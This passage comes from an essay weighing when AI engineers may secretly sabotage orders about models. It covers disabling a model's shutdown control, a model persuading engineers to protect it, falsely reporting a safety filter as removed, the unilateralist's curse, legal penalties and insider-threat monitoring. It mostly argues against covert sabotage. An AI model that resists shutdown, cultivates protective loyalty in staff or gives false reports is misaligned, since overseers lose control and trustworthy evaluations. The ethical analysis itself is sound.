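Her argument resembles a claim of self-defence, or defence of others. Delmas (2026) explains in *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience* that such a defence must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful course would work, and proportionate to the harm it prevents. The attackers' interests count for less in judging proportionality because they are responsible for the threat. The philosophers Lai and Lim, who defend some environmental sabotage, add that it can be fairer than a road blockade, which delays everybody, because it can burden the companies doing the damage. Blocking the transfer would similarly burden the officials who demanded it and hardly anyone else.

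Delmas does not think good motives are enough. She says that other considerations can outweigh the duty to resist, that nobody has a general right to uncivil disobedience, and that each kind needs its own justification. She also mentions officials and civilians in the American South who resisted federal orders to end racial segregation. Many of them were probably as sure of their cause as the engineer is of hers.

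### Objections and replies

The engineer may be wrong that she has no open alternative. On the Friday evening of the June-style cut-off, she could ask for the letter, call a lawyer, refuse, or comply under protest, so secret obstruction would fail the necessity test. A defender of sabotage can reply that "last resort" should not mean trying every hopeless option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls thought that people could stop using legal methods once past attempts, including other people's, had shown that the majority would not change its mind. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose colleagues reported the problem last month and lost their jobs need not report it herself. But she does need evidence of that kind, not just a general feeling that reporting is pointless.

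If an engineer secretly sabotages a control because she has misread an order, nobody knows there is a mistake to correct, and nobody can hold her responsible for the harm. If she refused openly, her manager could show her the paragraph she missed.

The best reply to the objection that secret sabotage avoids accountability is that the secrecy could be temporary. Edward Snowden secretly copied and leaked classified documents, but some philosophers count this as civil disobedience because he then identified himself and defended his actions. An engineer who sabotaged a control could give her lawyer a signed account and publish it as soon as the danger had passed. This would make her accountable, but too late to help anyone she had harmed by mistake.

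A saboteur also acts on partial information, though defenders of sabotage can fairly say that people who obey do too. They might add that the philosopher Helen Frowe thinks people may use force if they reasonably but mistakenly believe their lives are in danger. But a person facing an attacker can usually see the threat, while an engineer has to infer what officials will do with a model from a memo and perhaps some rumours, and each inference could be wrong.

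Sabotaging a safety control is also dangerous because the damage can outlast the dispute. Imagine that an engineer disables a model's shutdown control in March because she believes a pending order is political. The government drops the order two weeks later, but the control stays broken because the only person who knows would have to confess to get it repaired. In June the model begins attacking hospital networks, and the operators can't switch it off.

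Activists who use sabotage have sometimes warned the people it could hurt. When members of the group Earth First! put metal stakes in Oregon trees in 1983 to deter logging, they gave notice and marked some of the trees with yellow ribbons, because a spiked tree can injure a sawmill worker. An engineer who secretly breaks a shutdown control can't warn the people who rely on it without giving herself away. A defender of secret sabotage would answer that she should choose an act that affects only the disputed order and that she can undo on her own. This is a good answer, but it concedes a lot, because it rules out weakening any control that other people rely on in an emergency. It might still permit her to block a single transfer.

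Finally, an employer that discovers sabotage will trust all its engineers less. It may take away their access, treat the next honest objector as a suspect, or automate the work so that it doesn't depend on staff who might refuse. A defender of sabotage may say that a company involved in a grave wrong has no claim to its engineers' trust. She may also cite HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021), which argues that research on violent protest does not show that covert tactics alienate the public. That may be true of the public, but colleagues who had done nothing would still lose some of their own power to object, and the saboteur has to count that loss when judging whether the act is proportionate.

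### Why one mistaken engineer is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when each member of a group can act regardless of what the others think. Even if they all want the best for everyone, the person who most overestimates the benefits of acting decides for the whole group. The paper illustrates this with the release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released them, but almost nobody had. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and released them, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The same problem arises when any one member can spoil a plan that needs everybody's cooperation.

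If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose a company has 20 careful engineers who could each secretly block a legitimate order, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it illegitimate. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake and blocks the order is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If blocking it took five engineers, the chance that at least five made the same mistake would be only about 0.3 per cent.

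The second figure is too reassuring, because colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. They read the same messages, hear the same rumours and may ask the same AI model for advice. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a convincing false rumour goes round, and each engineer who hears it has a 50 per cent chance of believing it. Suppose they also make fewer mistakes at other times, so each engineer's overall error rate is still 5 per cent. The chance that at least five are wrong together is now about 5 per cent, nearly twenty times as high. Requiring agreement still helps, but most when the engineers have checked the facts separately.

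A defender of sabotage can apply the first calculation to monstrous orders. If each of the 20 engineers has even a 10 per cent chance of recognising such an order and blocking it, the order fails about 88 per cent of the time. Whether that justifies the good orders blocked by mistake depends on how many contested orders are monstrous. If two in every hundred are, the engineers would stop fewer than two bad orders on average and about 63 good ones. Each engineer would need an error rate of roughly 0.1 per cent for the group to block only about two good orders. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that engineers should almost never be willing to sabotage an order, even if some orders deserve it.

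Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share what they know before anyone acts. If they can't, each can consider what it would imply if no one else favoured acting, and so demand stronger evidence. In one version of their model, people's estimates of an action's value typically miss by about one unit. Two people then do best if each acts only when their own estimate is above 0.54. For four people, the threshold is 1. Another rule is to act only if a majority of those able to act would probably agree. An engineer can't safely ask her colleagues to vote on sabotage, but she can ask whether they think the order is legitimate. If they have seen the same documents and disagree with her, she should have a good reason to think she knows better.

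The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support this deference to the group. Bostrom and colleagues partly accept the point. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should leak them. But they reply that we may remember lone rebels who were right better than those who were wrong, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons. Engineers at a company where everyone fears the chief executive may also defer too much. Still, Ellsberg's example supports disclosure better than sabotage, because the leak, though irreversible, gave the public information to judge and left the government able to respond.

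The curse does not count against open refusal in the same way, because other people can override it. If one of the 20 engineers wrongly refuses, her manager can ask another. The order fails only if all 20 refuse, which is extremely unlikely if they judge independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of error. The exception is when only one engineer has the credentials needed to carry out the order.

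### Blocking an emergency shutdown out of loyalty

Suppose the authorities lawfully order an emergency shutdown of a model that is breaking into other companies' systems. An engineer secretly keeps it running because she is devoted to the company or to the model.

An engineer's loyalty to her company doesn't show that a shutdown order is wrong. The shutdown may cost the company a great deal of money, but that can't justify exposing strangers to an attack. She can also act openly, for example by telling the officials what will break or asking for a short delay. And because she would be interfering with a safety control, she could make a mistake that nobody can repair in time.

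Sabotage is harder to judge when an engineer acts out of loyalty to the model, because she may believe that it can suffer or has an interest in continuing to exist. Even if she is right, stopping a model does not normally delete it, and she can openly ask the company to keep the weights so that someone can restart it later. If the order requires deletion, she can argue against the deletion while the model is switched off. She should also consider how she came to feel so protective. A persuasive model might encourage the same loyalty in several engineers, in which case their agreement would be very weak evidence that they are right.

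This is the weakest of the three cases for sabotage. An engineer who believes a lawful shutdown is a mistake should say so and let someone else carry it out.

### Obstructing people who are seizing power

Suppose armed men loyal to a defeated president enter a data centre and order the staff to transfer a model to them. Courts have ruled that he must leave office, and he has ignored the rulings. An engineer could refuse openly, but the men might hurt her and force a colleague to make the transfer.

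She has much stronger grounds for secret obstruction than the engineer in the first case. The people giving the order have no lawful authority, the transfer could help them keep power, and nobody could reliably recover the weights afterwards. According to Delmas, about a fifth of the world's constitutions recognise a right to resist oppression. Germany's constitution gives all Germans the right to resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. Philosophers generally require much less justification for disobeying an illegitimate government, though they still expect resistance to be necessary and proportionate.

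It can be hard for an engineer to know whether officials are really trying to seize power. In a disputed election, each side may accuse the other of a coup. An elected government can also exceed its powers without losing all its authority, so she can't treat every unlawful demand as an attempt to seize power. She should look for public evidence that doesn't depend on her own politics, such as officials defying a final court ruling or a vote of the legislature.

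If she can still reach a judge, a legislator or an official who remains loyal to the constitution, she should ask for instructions. An official with the authority might order her to block the transfer, and she would then be obeying a lawful order. If she can't reach any of them, secret obstruction could be justified. She should do no more than stop the transfer, avoid endangering anyone, leave the emergency controls working, and explain what she did to a lawful authority as soon as it is safe. Very few engineers will be in this position, and many who think they are will be wrong.

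### Leaving a safeguard in place

In the third case, a manager tells an engineer to remove a filter that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks. The engineer leaves it in place and reports that she has removed it.

This looks much less serious because she hasn't broken anything, the model remains as safe as it was yesterday, and someone can remove the filter in minutes once the truth comes out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "rule departures", in which officials deliberately don't carry out a duty because they think this better serves the purpose of their office. The engineer might say she is doing her job, which is to keep the model safe.

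But even if she meant to make the model safer, other people will act on her false report. Suppose the manager wanted the filter off so that a safety team could measure how much damage the model could do without it. The team would see the model decline request after request and might conclude that it lacked the ability to do harm. The company could then release it with weaker protection than it needs.

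In most disputes, the engineer can get much of the same benefit by refusing openly. If she says, "I have not removed the filter, and I won't until the security team approves it," the filter stays on while they discuss it. The best argument for secrecy is that the company may replace her that afternoon if she refuses openly, whereas a secret refusal might protect people for weeks. That matters if the customer plans something terrible and no court or regulator will act, but then the case resembles the seizure of power and requires the same evidence to justify deception. In an ordinary disagreement about risk, her deception is wrong, though less dangerous than disabling a shutdown.

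### What the law can do to a saboteur

Even a morally justified saboteur could go to prison. Several existing laws might apply, depending on what she does:

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation | Usually 10 years for serious damage; life if she knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
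| US law on energy facilities | Wilfully damaging a power facility | 20 years for the most costly or disruptive damage; life if someone dies |
| US law on national-defence property | Damaging defence materials, premises or utilities in order to obstruct national defence | 20 years; life if someone dies |
| US law on false statements | Knowingly lying to federal officials about something that matters to their work | Usually 5 years |
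| UK Computer Misuse Act | Unauthorised acts that impair a computer or risk serious damage | 10 years; 14 years or life in the gravest cases |

American computer law counts making a system or its data unavailable as "damage", so an engineer could commit the offence without destroying any equipment. Valid credentials do not protect her. Michael Thomas, an IT manager at a Texas software company, deleted files and disabled backups before leaving his job. He argued that he had permission because deleting files was part of his work. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected this, since nobody had authorised him to harm the company's systems. In 2025 a judge sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years in prison for sabotaging his employer's network. Both men had grievances against their employers. A judge might be more lenient with an engineer who acted on conscience, but she would still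 have committed the offence.

An engineer who merely leaves a filter in place has probably not damaged a computer. But if she tells a government customer that she removed it, she may have made a criminal false statement. The same law could apply if she sabotaged a shutdown and then told federal investigators about a made-up technical fault.

An engineer charged with secret sabotage might plead necessity, a defence for someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. American courts usually require an imminent harm, no reasonable legal alternative, and good grounds to expect that the act would prevent the harm. The defence fails if she could have refused openly or called a lawyer. In 2001 the Supreme Court said it was an open question whether federal courts could allow the defence when a statute doesn't provide for it. A court would be especially reluctant to allow it if Congress had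 made it a crime to defy a shutdown order, because Congress would already have decided which harm was worse.

Some lawyers and philosophers also propose an excuse for people who act on deep moral conviction. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, Brownlee (2023) gives a rationale for extending such a defence to non-violent climate activists. She argues that it suits civil disobedience because those activists are willing to be seen and to bear the risks of their convictions. A secret saboteur would find this defence much harder to use.

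Whistleblower laws protect disclosures and sometimes refusals, but not sabotage. If the engineer also reports the order to a regulator, her report may still be a protected disclosure, but her employer can dismiss her for the sabotage. It can also easily use the sabotage to attack her credibility, even if everything in the report is true.

### When insider-threat programmes catch honest staff

Employers look for saboteurs through insider-threat programmes, which monitor staff for signs of theft, espionage or deliberate damage. In 2011, after Chelsea Manning leaked military and diplomatic files, President Obama ordered federal agencies with classified networks to set up these programmes. Contractors that hold classified information must have them too, which can include AI companies with defence work. Companies that fear the theft of model weights also have good reason to watch for unusual behaviour.

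An honest reporter can look much like a saboteur. She may open files outside her usual project, work late, save old test results and complain about management. In a hypothetical company of 4,000 people, two are planning sabotage and 40 are collecting evidence for an honest report. A monitoring system flags 90 per cent of both groups and 1 per cent of everyone else. Of its roughly 77 alerts, 36 concern honest reporters and only about two concern saboteurs. If investigators treat every alert as sabotage, they will spend much of their time frightening people who were trying to help.

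Obama's order says that the programmes must not be used to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing, but this rule can be hard to follow in practice. In 2014 Senator Grassley complained that the FBI had told his staff whistleblowers would need to register so that its programme could avoid them, which would be hard for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

A company can reduce the problem by keeping hotline records away from the monitoring team and having someone outside management review any alert about a person who has raised a concern. It should also tell staff how to preserve evidence lawfully, so they don't have to guess which downloads will look suspicious. An engineer preparing a report should avoid copying files in bulk and should contact her lawyer from a personal device. If security staff question her, she should ask for that lawyer and not invent an innocent explanation, because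 a lie would make an honest report look like sabotage.
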